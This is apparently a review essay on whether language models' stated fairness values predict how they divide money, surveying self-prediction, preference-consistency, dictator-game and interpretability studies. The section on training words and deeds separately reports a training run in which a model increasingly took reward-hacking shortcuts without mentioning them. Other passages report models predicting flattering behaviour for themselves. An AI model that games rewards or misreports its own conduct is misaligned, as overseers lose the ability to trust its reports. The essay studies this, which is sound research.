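The scoring method could account for much of the negative correlation. One version of the questionnaire described unbiased sorting and the other described fast, intuitive sorting, and the researchers reversed the sign of the behavioural score to match the version. A model that always preferred unbiased sorting and always made the same stereotyped associations would therefore show a negative correlation. The associations did in fact hardly change in response to the questionnaire. If scoring is the explanation, the model's stated intentions would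 still conflict with its associations, but firmer intentions would not be making those associations more stereotyped.

The researchers assigned models 30 different personas to test whether they lose the link between their statements and choices because they have no settled identity from one conversation to the next. With personas, models' descriptions of themselves became steadier in three-quarters of the combinations of model and task, but no model regained a link it had lost. In separate conversations, the correlation rose only to 0.09 for sycophancy and fell from 0.53 to 0.38 for honesty. A company that tells its model to be a fair-minded manager may therefore get more consistent statements about fairness without getting fairer allocations.

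A model's answer to a question may not predict what it does as an agent, working through software with little supervision, even if the question closely matches the choice it faces. An agent that awarded bonuses might have to work out from timesheets and emails that two people had contributed equally, then enter the payments itself. In *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue that answers to short descriptions are unlikely to represent how agents behave, because the inputs, the available actions and the processing in between all differ. They describe their argument as preliminary and the issue as open.

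### Whether a model knows how it behaves

A model may also predict its choices badly because it does not know how it behaves. People are often thought to have privileged access to their own minds, meaning they can know their mental states in a way nobody else can. For example, you can tell that you are hungry without watching yourself eat. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) applies this idea to models. A model would have privileged access only if its reports depended on internal states that an outside observer cannot reach. An accurate report is not enough to show this, because an observer might be able to predict the same thing from general knowledge, just as anyone who knows how people drive can predict that a driver will stop at the next red light.

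In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) examined whether models know their own behaviour well enough to predict it. They used nine behavioural tests on nine models, running three of the models both with and without reasoning. Each test covers a range of situations, such as different exam subjects in the sycophancy test. For each subject, the researchers measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when a user insisted on a different one. They asked the model to predict these rates and correlated its predictions with the measured rates. A model that knew itself well would predict higher rates for the subjects in which it gave way more often.

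The researchers also asked each model the same questions about "capable AI agents in general" and checked how well other models' answers about themselves predicted that model's behaviour.

| Source of the prediction | Given a description of the situation | Given the exact test items |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| The model, about AI agents in general | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Other models, about themselves (averaged) | 0.10 | 0.35 |

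Models' direct self-reports were almost useless for predicting their behaviour. Showing models the exact items improved their predictions considerably, but this is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because their answers about AI agents in general predicted their own behaviour just as well, and other models' answers did at least as well. A model's predictions also fitted other models' behaviour nearly as well as its own (0.25 against 0.27). Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have a general theory of how AI assistants behave and very little knowledge of themselves.

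A record of a model's behaviour in some situations helped predict its behaviour in others, but the model itself still had no advantage in using that record. Models given their own records scored 0.19 when predicting their behaviour in the remaining situations, while a different model given the same records scored 0.28.

The test of demographic bias comes closest to measuring fairness. A model decides whether somebody should receive a loan, a job or parole, and the researchers compare its rate of favourable answers for different groups with its rate for 40-year-old white men. Models differ a lot on this measure, so accurate self-reports could have tracked the differences. But the models' self-reports correlated with their measured bias at −0.11, while their answers about AI agents in general correlated with it at 0.15. When the models were shown the exact test items, both correlations were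 0.26. A model's account of how its own decisions treat different groups therefore predicts its bias no better than its account of how AI systems in general treat them.

For demographic bias, a model's predictions from the exact items still added a little information about its own bias after the researchers controlled for how other models behaved (a partial correlation of 0.15). This might reflect slight self-knowledge, but it could also come from the model reading the items in a way that the other models' behaviour did not capture.

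Models also gave more flattering answers when asked about themselves. On the six tests where a high rate means harmful behaviour, they predicted lower rates for themselves than for a generic agent, by 15 percentage points when they had only a description of the test and by 9 points when they had the items. When a test measured knowledge, and a high rate was therefore good, they predicted higher rates for themselves. The effect did not appear for demographic bias, perhaps because that test measures the difference between two groups' rates and neither direction is obviously more flattering. A question such as "Would you treat these employees unfairly?" does have an obviously flattering answer, so the effect may well appear there.

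Self-reports from the newer and larger models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) were only 0.02 more accurate than those from the smaller models on the four tests suited to the comparison. The interval ran from −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest improvement remains possible.

Other research has found signs of privileged access. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which a model trained to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations was more accurate than a second model trained on records of the first model's behaviour. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports a finding by Betley and colleagues that a model trained on examples of insecure code can state that it writes insecure code, although nobody trained it to say so. However, Song and colleagues found that models' judgements about whether sentences were grammatical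 matched their own internal probabilities no better than those of other models.

These findings may be compatible, because the models had to report different things. Binder and colleagues asked what a model would do with one particular prompt. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that the answer may be represented in the same computation that would produce the behaviour, and that training can teach the model to read it there. A rate over many situations, such as how often a model divides bonuses equally over a year, is not represented in any single computation. When Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour, the models learned to predict that kind of behaviour better, but the training also changed the behaviour, so the predictions partly described the model as it had been before. The gains did not carry over broadly to other kinds of behaviour.

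### When the model may decline to choose

Many of the reported gaps come from questions that force a model to take a side. Andric's test of altruism, for example, had no balanced option. Gu and colleagues had to leave Claude 3.7 Sonnet out of their comparison because it stayed neutral on about 84 per cent of the general questions, even though the instructions allowed only two answers.

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) measured how much the answer format matters. They had 24 models choose between pairs of 16 abstract values, such as privacy and justice, and ranked the values for each model from the answers. They derived a second ranking from the model's choices in 3,000 dilemmas and compared the two with a rank correlation, which is 1 when the orders are identical. Sometimes the models had to pick a side, and sometimes they could also answer "equal preference" or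 "depends". The researchers left these neutral answers out of the rankings.

When models had to pick a side in both the abstract value comparisons and the dilemmas, the correlations between their stated preferences and their choices varied widely. The correlations rose markedly when models could answer neutrally in the abstract comparisons but still had to choose in the dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. The rise came from a change in which of its statements counted, not from better conduct. Models answered neutrally in 48 to 100 per cent of the abstract comparisons, and the preferences they still stated matched their choices better.

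This helps explain some of the gap. A model that would answer "it depends" when asked about equality and efficiency has to choose one in a forced-choice test, and the researcher records the choice as an endorsement. If the model later favours the other in a particular case, it contradicts a statement it would not have made freely. But the higher correlation covers only the comparisons on which models will give a definite answer. It leaves out the hard ones, where an employer might most want to know what the model will do.

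Allowing neutral answers in the dilemmas as well lowered the correlations to near zero or below for many models. Few models then took sides often enough to produce a reliable ranking, so the low correlations do not show that the models ignored their values. The same model can therefore appear to follow its stated values closely, loosely or not at all, depending on the options offered.

Mahajan and colleagues also tried to bring each model's choices closer to its stated ranking by giving it that ranking as an instruction before the dilemmas. The results were inconsistent, and the Claude models moved further from their rankings. This is compatible with the priming that Kocielnik and colleagues found, because their questionnaire asked about deferring to other people, which is also what the next task tested. A list of 16 values does not specify which of them a dilemma involves or what they require.

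### When the model reasons first

Another possible remedy is to have the model think before it acts. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen tested this in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), using requests for advice about personal and ethical dilemmas. For each dilemma, a model stated whether the advice should encourage, discourage or be neutral towards each of ten values. It then wrote its advice, either immediately or after four steps of written reasoning, and a separate model judged which values the advice supported. The table shows how well the advice matched the stated values in 500 dilemmas, measured by an F1 score averaged over the three labels.

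| Model | Immediate reply | Reply after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.44 | 0.40 |

Random labels would score about 0.30. Reasoning made the match slightly worse in three models and slightly better in Gemini 3 Flash, which was still far from a perfect match. All four differences were statistically significant. Two of the three models that got worse are small and the third, GPT-4o, is old, so the decline may not be typical of models trained to reason at length.

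Rakshit and colleagues call the pattern "pseudo-deliberation", the appearance of principled reasoning without matching behaviour. They found that GPT-4o often brought up values such as achievement and power in its reasoning, then left them out of its advice. This may still be sound deliberation, which can include considering a reason and deciding that others outweigh it. The scoring also counts advice that does not mention a value as neutral towards it. A model that said advice should encourage achievement would therefore lose marks for a reply that helped someone succeed without expressing a view about success.

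## Whether a model's allocations reveal a stable preference

A model may choose in a regular way even if its statements are a poor guide to its choices, and the constitutive reading of the second premise requires only a regular pattern of choice. Economists would also ask whether the choices fit a single ranking of the options and stay the same under irrelevant changes, such as reordering a list. Researchers have tested language models for both, though more often with investments and moral questions than with decisions about fair shares.

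### Scores with the form of utilities

Before a model produces a token, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The softmax rule turns these scores into probabilities. If uᵢ is the score of token i and τ is the temperature, then

P(i) = e^(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ e^(uⱼ/τ).

Suppose the manager asks for a one-letter answer, where A means $50 each and B means $60 and $40, and the model's scores are 2 for A and 1 for B. If we ignore all other tokens, the chance of A is e²/(e² + e), or 73 per cent, at temperature 1. It rises to 88 per cent at temperature 0.5 and falls to 62 per cent at temperature 2, but A is the more probable answer at every temperature.

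Economists already had this formula, as Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out. In the random utility model, associated with the economist Daniel McFadden, each option has a fixed utility plus a random shock, and a person picks the option with the higher total. This explains why the same commuter might take the bus on some days and the train on others. If the shocks are independent and follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the difference between two shocks follows a logistic curve. The chance that A has the higher total is then

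P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u_A − u_B)/τ)),

which is the softmax rule for two options. Economists have to estimate a commuter's utilities from many journeys, but they can read an open model's scores directly.

This exact match is not evidence that the scores are values. Any list of positive probabilities fits the softmax formula, because we can set each score to τ times the logarithm of its probability. A model completing "The capital of France is" also gives "Paris" a higher score than "Lyon", and nobody would call that a preference for Paris. The formula also does not guarantee that the equal split keeps its higher score when the manager lists the options in the opposite order. Buchanan and Foster therefore treat stability across prompts as something to test.

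### Twelve models choosing investments

The tests concern risk rather than fairness. Twelve models chose between portfolios described by expected return and standard deviation, each answering with a single letter and without reasoning first. The table shows five of the six tests, each scored from 0 to 1.

| Test | What a perfect score requires | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Favouring a portfolio with a higher return and less risk | 1 for every model |
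| Continuity | Passing through indifference as one portfolio gradually goes from worse than another to better | 1 for every model |
| Transitivity | Favouring X over Z after favouring X over Y and Y over Z | 0.857 for Claude Haiku 4.5, at least 0.957 for the rest |
| Reflexivity | Giving identical portfolios labelled A and B equal chances | 0 to 0.836 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keeping the same odds between two portfolios when a clearly worse third one joins them | 0.122 to 0.920 |

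The models ranked portfolios sensibly but were very sensitive to presentation. When two labels stood for the same portfolio, nine of the 12 models gave one label more than 95 per cent of the probability on average, which corresponds to a reflexivity score below 0.1. To remove this bias from the other comparisons, Buchanan and Foster averaged the results over different orderings of the options. The near-perfect scores therefore describe a model's choices after correction for position, whereas a single query gives an uncorrected answer.

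Buchanan and Foster consider the order bias harmless when the portfolios are identical, since the investor ends up with the same thing either way. The bias would do harm when a model divides money between people. If nothing in the model favours Ann or Ben, it might rate "$60 for Ann, $40 for Ben" and the reverse equally, and the order of the two options would then decide who gets the extra $20.

An irrelevant third option could also have a large effect. Both Claude models scored about 0.5, which corresponds to a threefold change in the odds of choosing one of the original two portfolios over the other. A change of that size could reverse a weak preference, but usually not a strong one. If the same holds for bonuses, a manager could change how often the model splits the money equally by adding a pointless option, such as paying nobody.

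Having run these tests, Buchanan and Foster estimated each model's attitude to risk from the formula

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and a larger β means a stronger dislike of risk. Every model had a positive β, but the values ranged from about 0.0031 for Qwen3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B. Consider a choice between a return of 5 per cent with a standard deviation of 10 and a return of 8 per cent with a standard deviation of 25. For Qwen, the formula gives the safer portfolio a value of 4.6 and the riskier one 5.9. For Ministral, the values are 3.6 and 0.1. The two models therefore rank the portfolios in opposite orders, though neither does so firmly. On the estimated link between value and score, Qwen would pick the riskier portfolio about 60 per cent of the time and Ministral the safer one about 58 per cent of the time.

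The researchers could also set a model's risk attitude. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B (trained it further on a narrow task) towards β = 0.0001 in one version and 0.0045 in another. On choices the model had not seen in training, they estimated β at 0.000087 and 0.00456. They say that both targets lie within the 95 per cent intervals. Their standard errors put both just outside, but the misses hardly matter in practice. The same training nearly removed the position bias, raising the reflexivity score from 0.836 to about 0.99.

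A stable pattern of choice can therefore result from deliberate training. A company could perhaps train a model to prefer equal bonuses in the same way, although this experiment did not test that. The experiment also measured only what a model picks before it reasons, and Buchanan and Foster leave open whether the same preferences govern longer deliberation.

### Moral questions with a price

In an earlier study, *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, first released in December 2024, Seror (2025) applied the economists' test to moral opinions. He asked 39 models five questions, such as whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to prevent emotional harm, or to restrict individual autonomy for the good of society. In each of 161 rounds, a model had to choose one of 100 ready-made sets of answers. Each round put a different constraint on the sets, and under these constraints raising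 one answer might mean lowering another. The constraints work like prices, so the choices can be checked against GARP.

Because the 100 sets were a random sample, they might not include a model's favourite answers, and even a consistent model could violate GARP. Seror therefore compared each model with simulated choosers who picked at random from the same sets. Seven of the 39 models did better than 95 per cent of the random choosers, and two of those did better than 99 per cent. Luck alone would produce about two passes at the 95 per cent level, so some of the seven probably chose systematically. But the test did not distinguish the other 32 from random choosers at that level, and a model could pass without satisfying GARP exactly.

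The moral views Seror inferred were mostly moderate. On a scale from 0 to 5, the seven models' preferred answers lay between 2.2 and 3.06. When answering without constraints, models tended to express less agreement than their constrained choices implied with using personal data without consent, restricting autonomy and letting machines make moral decisions. This resembles a gap between stated and revealed preference, although both sets of responses are survey answers. Seror did not test whether the answers would stay the same if the wording changed or whether they would carry over into action.

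Later work suggests that reasoning makes models more consistent. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested several families of models on four axioms of rational choice. They found that models satisfied the axioms more often when they reasoned before answering, and concluded that models often fail even basic requirements when they don't. Buchanan and Foster's 12 models did better than that without reasoning, perhaps because averaging over the order of the options hid much of the instability and because comparing two pairs of numbers is easy.

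### What moves a model's split

The dictator game bears more directly on fairness. *Benevolent Dictators?* (Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2025) gave it to eight models, most of them small or already dated, such as Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4.1 mini. The study ran ten neutral versions of the request ten times each, and also varied the sum, the unit and the system prompt. Four of the system prompts came from real products, and others were very short, such as "You are a helpful assistant."

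Most models' splits centred on 50/50, whatever the researchers changed, whereas people in dictator games give away about 28 per cent on average. However, a model loses nothing by giving half away, because it could not spend the money if it kept it.

The spread around 50/50 differed greatly between models. Claude 3 Haiku hardly moved from an equal split. Gemini 2.0 Flash was erratic and gave away far more when the sum was in "BTC" than when it was in "Bitcoin". The short system prompts made little difference to most models, but the long one written for DeepSeek's product made several models more generous, including Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini. A business that gives its assistant a long list of instructions about tone and format may therefore unintentionally change how the assistant divides money.

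Tak and colleagues changed the model's apparent mood, either by describing an emotion in the prompt for it to simulate or by adding a pattern associated with the emotion directly to its internal activity. Induced sadness made Qwen3, a small reasoning model, give more in the dictator game, as sadness does in some studies of people. When Qwen3 received offers, sadness and disgust made it reject unfair ones more often.

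Describing the emotion in the prompt often had extreme effects. Even mild fear stopped the model from gambling altogether. In its reasoning, the model treated the emotion as a premise, as though working out how a frightened person ought to choose. When a sad person is more generous, what they want may really have changed for a while, whereas a model told to be sad may only be following an instruction. The shift in the model's choices is therefore weak evidence of what it prefers when the prompt doesn't specify a mood.

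### Inside a generous split

A pattern of allocations would be better evidence of a disposition if the same internal process produced it in different situations. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for such a process in Llama 3.1 8B. They had the model divide 100 units with an anonymous recipient under prompts that differed by a single word.

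| Description in the prompt | Average share given away |
|---|---|
| "Generous" decision maker | 49.1% |
| No description | 46.4% |
| "Selfish" decision maker | 22.1% |

To find out what changed inside the model, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, tools that break a network's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They kept 2,048 features whose activity consistently differed between generous and selfish prompts, even when the sum or the wording changed. Some of these features raised the probability of words such as "split" and "equal", and others raised the probability of "zero" and "minimal".

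The researchers then changed the features while leaving the prompt alone. Under the generous prompt, they took a group of features that are more active in multi-step reasoning problems than in judgements of sentiment or stereotypes, and replaced their activity with the values recorded under the selfish prompt. Average giving fell by 10.3 percentage points. Doing the same to a similar number of features with the opposite profile lowered giving by 1.0 point, and doing it to a random set of the remaining features lowered it by 0.6. So the first group helps cause the difference between generous and selfish splits.

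The same features affected other games. In a trust game, where an investor decides how much money to give another player, the model invested 16.4 per cent of its money on average. Pushing the features in the generous direction raised this to 43.2 per cent, and pushing them in the selfish direction lowered it to 2.8 per cent. These changes hardly affected the model's answers to three numerical puzzles, so they were not simply making all numbers larger.

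This is the best evidence so far that a model's sharing in different games has a common cause, which experiments on people outside the laboratory mostly failed to find. But it does not show that the model has a generous or selfish character of its own. Zhang and colleagues found the features by telling the model which character to play, so the features may represent the role in the prompt. Adjusting them changes the split, but something else may produce most of the 46.4 per cent that the model gives without an assigned role.

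### One ranking or many

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) make the boldest claim for stable preferences. They asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a set of 500, which ranged from "You receive a kayak" to "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They fitted a utility to each outcome, allowing for some random variation, and checked how well the utilities predicted choices left out of the fitting.

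Larger and more capable models had more coherent preferences. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle that GARP rules out, compared with a quarter if choices were random. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge in language models as they grow.

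Some of these apparent values were ugly. The researchers calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They noted that the same model might deny valuing one country's people above another's if asked outright.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the lack of a neutral answer had produced this result. They had GPT-4o compare the same countries on two scales. On a four-point scale without a midpoint, it favoured some countries over others, as before. On a five-point scale that included "No preference", it chose that answer in every comparison. They argue that such answers result largely from the question format and do not reveal stable inner preferences.

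Their other experiments support the same conclusion. They gave five models survey questions and reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for a number instead of the full text. By their measure, these changes often shifted the models' answers more than nationality shifts people's. In a simulated hiring task, asking a model to explain itself before rating cover letters changed its ratings on three of six cultural dimensions, and so did casting it as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. It may be reasonable for ratings to vary with the role, since a coach and an employer look for different things in a letter.

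Mazeika and colleagues had already addressed some of these worries. In GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the fitted utilities correlated strongly across seven languages, different option labels, misspellings and reworded questions. The researchers also interpreted position bias as a model's way of expressing indifference when it has no other way to do so. Offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o picked whichever came first. It reliably picked the money when the sum rose to $10,000 and the car when the sum fell to $1,000. Averaging over both orders also made the fitted utilities much better at predicting choices across many models.

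That is a good explanation of position bias, but it doesn't settle the dispute about lives. Khan and colleagues reproduced the lean towards some countries under forced choice, so both sides agree that it exists. It could be a real difference in how the model values people, or a tie-breaker that it uses only when it must choose. The ratio of ten to one seems to rule out a tie-breaker, but it depends heavily on how Mazeika and colleagues calculated it. They fitted the utility of saving N people from a country as

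U(N) = a ln N + b.

If two countries have the same a but their values of b differ by d, the exchange rate between them is e^(d/a). With a = 1, a rate of ten to one requires d = 2.3. With a = 0.2, meaning the model barely responds to the number of lives, the same rate requires only d = 0.46. If each utility also varies with a standard deviation of 1, the model would favour one country in 95 per cent of equal-number choices in the first case and 63 per cent in the second. The same exchange rate can therefore come from a strong preference or from a slight preference combined with low sensitivity to numbers. Khan and colleagues did not calculate exchange rates, so we cannot tell from their result which it was. A better test would offer the neutral answer while varying how many people each option saves.

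*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) supports part of each side's case. It repeated the utility fitting with seven newer models and four kinds of outcome (religions, animals, countries and policies). The utilities correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices on average, but the study's main finding is a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour. This gap matters because Mazeika and colleagues say their method mainly measures stated preferences, and a model never receives the outcome it picks.

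*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) concludes that several underlying rankings predict a model's choices better than one. If a model had a single ranking plus random noise, its cycles should occur at random among options of similar value. The study found more structure than that, even when the prompt and the order of the options stayed fixed. This is compatible with the high accuracy of a single ranking, since the few choices it gets wrong may still follow a pattern. A model that ranks divisions by equality in some comparisons and by merit in others would make few random errors, but it would have no single standard of fairness for its allocations to reveal.

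Similar problems arise when a model judges what somebody else wants. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models how much a person would pay for various items. If the answers are $30 for one item and $20 for another, the person should need $10 to accept the second in place of the first. The models' answers were too inconsistent for one utility function to summarise them. When a manager asks a model to allocate according to the manager's preferences, the model's judgments of those preferences are therefore a further source of inconsistency, separate from any preferences the model has.

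### The conditions applied to fairness

The five conditions for treating a choice as good evidence of a preference fare differently when the choice is a division of money.

| Condition | Evidence from models | Status for fairness |
|---|---|---|
| The chooser knows the options | The prompt lists them | Met for menus, less clear when a model must construct the division itself |
| Its beliefs about the consequences are correct | All 12 models favoured portfolios that were plainly better | Probably met for simple sums, untested for most harder divisions |
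| The consequences are real, and it expects them to be | The games and surveys were hypothetical | Largely untested |
| The preference is stable | Equal splits are common, but one word about character, or an induced mood, changes giving | Met by some models in the simplest game |
| Irrelevant features make no difference | Position, added options, units and long system prompts can all change choices | Fails for several models |

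Consistency with GARP is a separate question. Mazeika and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models chose rationally in a handful of budget tasks, so a model might well pass Andreoni and Miller's test. None of the experiments above used the version that the manager's request calls for, in which a model divides money between two other people and the cost of giving to one of them varies. Even a pass could reflect the order of the names, because a model that always gave everything to the person named first would satisfy GARP as long as that order stayed the same. The test would therefore have to swap the names as well as vary the prices.

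Researchers would also need to know whether a model that favours equality in one task also does so in others. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) gives models 15 choice tests, some about social preferences, to see whether their answers agree with the preferences inferred from how the models play strategic games.

So far, the evidence of stability is strongest for the equal split of a plain sum of money, which agrees with an endorsement of equal shares. It is weaker for splits that would contradict that endorsement, such as $60 and $40 for equal contributors. Before treating one of these as a preference, the manager would have to show that the model still chooses it when the names are reordered and when the company's system prompt is removed.

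## Whether the comparison with people holds for a trained text predictor

Suppose the manager does this, and the model keeps splitting the bonus $60 and $40 while still endorsing equal pay. If a human manager did the same, we would suspect them of favouritism or of not meaning what they said. Judging the model in the same way requires the third premise, that its endorsements are related to its allocations as a person's words are to their conduct. Finding similar correlations in models and people would not establish this premise, because gaps of the same size between words and conduct can have different causes. Models differ from people in at least five ways that cast doubt on the premise, though each doubt has a reply.

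### Describing a payment and making one

When a person praises equal pay and then hands one worker $60 and another $40, researchers can compare what she says with what she does. A model produces text in both cases. When researchers have it play the dictator game, they describe a sum of money and a recipient, neither of which exists, and the model writes a number. This resembles asking a student what she would do with $10 without giving her the money. If the resemblance holds, many studies of models' allocations only compare one kind of statement with another.

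One reply is that speech is also behaviour. Campbell treated a refusal by letter and a refusal at the desk as two responses that might express the same prejudice, and what a model says about fairness and how it divides a sum could likewise express the same value. This reply preserves the comparison with people but weakens the argument's conclusion, because conduct cannot in general be a better guide than speech if speech is a kind of conduct.

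Another reply is that a model's text can move real money. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, observed that a model with access to email or a bank account can do real harm even if it is only playing a part, for example by tricking someone into sending money to a real account. Models now operate software as agents, so what they write can directly trigger a payment.

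| Situation | Bonus example | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|
| Vignette | The model reads about two imaginary employees and writes a split | How it answers a question about dividing money |
| Simulated task | An agent works out contributions from invented timesheets and enters payments in a copy of the payroll system | How it divides money when it has to find the facts and use software |
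| Deployed decision | The agent does the same in the real system, and two people receive the money | What it does under the company's own instructions, with real records |

The dictator games, the kidney stories and the pirates' treasure were all vignettes. But whether a model's answer counts as a decision depends partly on what happens outside the model. If a manager copies the answer into the payroll, it becomes a real allocation, although nothing in the model's processing has changed. A person usually knows whether the money is real, whereas a model's answer can draw only on its weights and the text in its context window.

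We can learn more about a model from a simulation than about a person from a laboratory game. If the simulated task contained exactly the same text as the real one, the model would assign the same probabilities to its possible outputs, apart from small rounding differences. In practice the texts will differ, because invented inboxes are often shorter and tidier than real ones. The more of these differences the designers remove, the better the simulation is as evidence.

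### A chooser with nothing to lose

Batson's account of moral hypocrisy assumes that people are tempted to act selfishly. His participants were tempted because the better task came with a raffle ticket. A language model that divides money has no use for the money, so selfishness cannot explain its unequal splits as it would a person's, and it sacrifices nothing when it splits generously.

In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested whether the loss of points that exist only in the prompt can still restrain a model. In each round of their game, two players had earned 30 points together, and one of them proposed how to split the points. The proposals ranged from 15 each to 20 for the proposer and 10 for the other player. An observer with 10 points could accept the split or give up between 0 and 9 points to reduce the proposer's earnings to zero. Punishing did not help the other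 player, so an observer who cared only about points would never give any up to do it.

The main study compared 1,017 adults with 4,068 simulated participants, produced by four models from 2024 and 2025. Each participant made 60 decisions. People punished more as the splits became more unequal and less as punishment became more expensive. The models punished more often than people overall. Their punishment rate jumped when the split changed from 15 and 15 to 16 and 14, then stayed high and fairly level as the splits grew more unequal.

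The researchers measured what drove the decisions by training a program to predict them and calculating how far each factor moved its predictions towards punishment (a positive number) or away from it (a negative number). "Emotion" means the feelings participants reported after seeing the split.

| Who decided | Influence of cost | Influence of reported emotion |
|---|---|---|
| People | −0.286 | 0.189 |
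| o3-mini | −0.229 | 0.567 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.182 | 0.556 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.091 | 0.444 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.142 | 0.079 |

Three of the four models were less likely to punish when punishing cost more, though the effect was smaller than in people. The two that reason before answering (o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1) came closest to the human figure. GPT-3.5 was more likely to punish when the cost was higher. A cost the model will never pay can therefore still affect its choices, and newer models may respond to it more as people do.

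The contrast with people is also smaller than it looks, because the people had little at stake. A point was worth 0.01 yuan, so the most expensive punishment cost them little more than one US cent. They seem to have been reluctant to lose points regardless of the money. On the other hand, Liu and colleagues described a real participant to each simulated one, including age, gender and scores on psychological tests. Without these descriptions, the models' answers matched people's less closely. Some of the models' sensitivity to cost may therefore reflect the people they were imitating.

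Weak sensitivity to cost changes what a costly act can show. Suppose a chooser punishes an unfair split whenever

v > λc,

where v is how much they care about punishing it, c is the cost in points and λ is how much they mind losing a point. If they punish at a cost of 9, we learn that v is greater than 9λ. For someone who minds losing points, this means they care a good deal. If λ is 0, we learn only that v is greater than 0, which would be true of the faintest dislike of unfairness. A model that gives up nine of its ten points to punish a 16 to 14 split may thus look passionate about fairness when it is only indifferent to points.

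The model's lack of self-interest matters less in the bonus example. A human manager who divides $100 between two employees does not keep any of it either, and Juliet gains nothing by marking down her black students' essays. People also depart from their standards through bias, haste or habit, and a model could have something similar. But without self-interest, we lose the most familiar reason for trusting deeds over words, which is that deeds require some sacrifice.

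### Training words and deeds separately

Training can change what a model writes about its conduct without improving the conduct. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a case from a small training run that was not part of any production model. The run concerned reward hacking, or getting a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. Training put pressure on the model's written reasoning as well as its solutions.

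Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results showing that signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent during training, while the use of shortcut-related words in its reasoning fell by 61 per cent. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the training process, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so training pressure on the reasoning probably caused the change.

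If the number of shortcuts rose as much as the signs of them did, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The model would have mentioned about 89 of the first 100 and 80 of the later 126, so the number it left unmentioned would have risen from about 11 to 46. It still mentioned most of its shortcuts, but anyone who judged its honesty by how often it used words such as "hack" would have thought it was improving.

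This case concerns cheating rather than fairness, and how a model describes its actions rather than its principles. But the same thing could happen with bonuses if raters judge only what the model says about equal pay.

Training can make people's words differ from their actions too. An employee may learn on a course which remarks about colleagues to avoid, but go on promoting the same sort of person as before. The difference between people and language models is partly one of degree, since no employer can use thousands of examples to change what someone says about fairness without changing the rest of their behaviour.

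Training sometimes changes a model's behaviour and its description of itself together. Betley and colleagues trained a model only on examples of insecure code, and it could also report that it wrote such code. We should expect this if post-training refines a single character, as Marks and colleagues think, because a change in how the character acts would also change how it describes itself. We do not know which kinds of training have this effect and which make behaviour and self-description diverge.

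A model's allocations are not always more authentic than its statements, because developers can train either one separately. Buchanan and Foster trained a model's choices between investments directly, and set its attitude to risk almost exactly where they wanted it. A company could likewise train its model to split every bonus equally and pay no attention to what it says about pay, so that training would have shaped the splits more than the statements. We would need records of the training to find out which output a developer has shaped more.

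### Who does the choosing

A manager's bonus decisions are the manager's own, but a model's could belong to the network, to the character it is playing or to whoever prompted it. Shanahan and colleagues describe a purely pre-trained model as a simulator that can play countless characters. In their account, the characters can seem to have beliefs and preferences, but the simulator has none of its own, and none of the characters is its real voice.

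They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to guess it. A person playing fairly picks an object at the start. A model that has not written one down only gives answers that fit its earlier ones. If the user gives up, asks what the object was and then has the software regenerate that reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well, which means it had never picked one.

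The same test would work on the bonus. After a $60/$40 split, the manager could ask which principle the model followed, then regenerate the reply many times. If the answer varies between seniority, effort and the difficulty of the work, the model probably did not follow any of them when it made the split. A consistent answer would be weaker evidence that the model did follow the principle it names, because one excuse may be the most probable. Shanahan and colleagues note that a hidden monologue could fix the object in advance, and many current models do write reasoning before they answer. If the model writes down a principle before dividing the money, that principle is at least in its context window when it makes the split.

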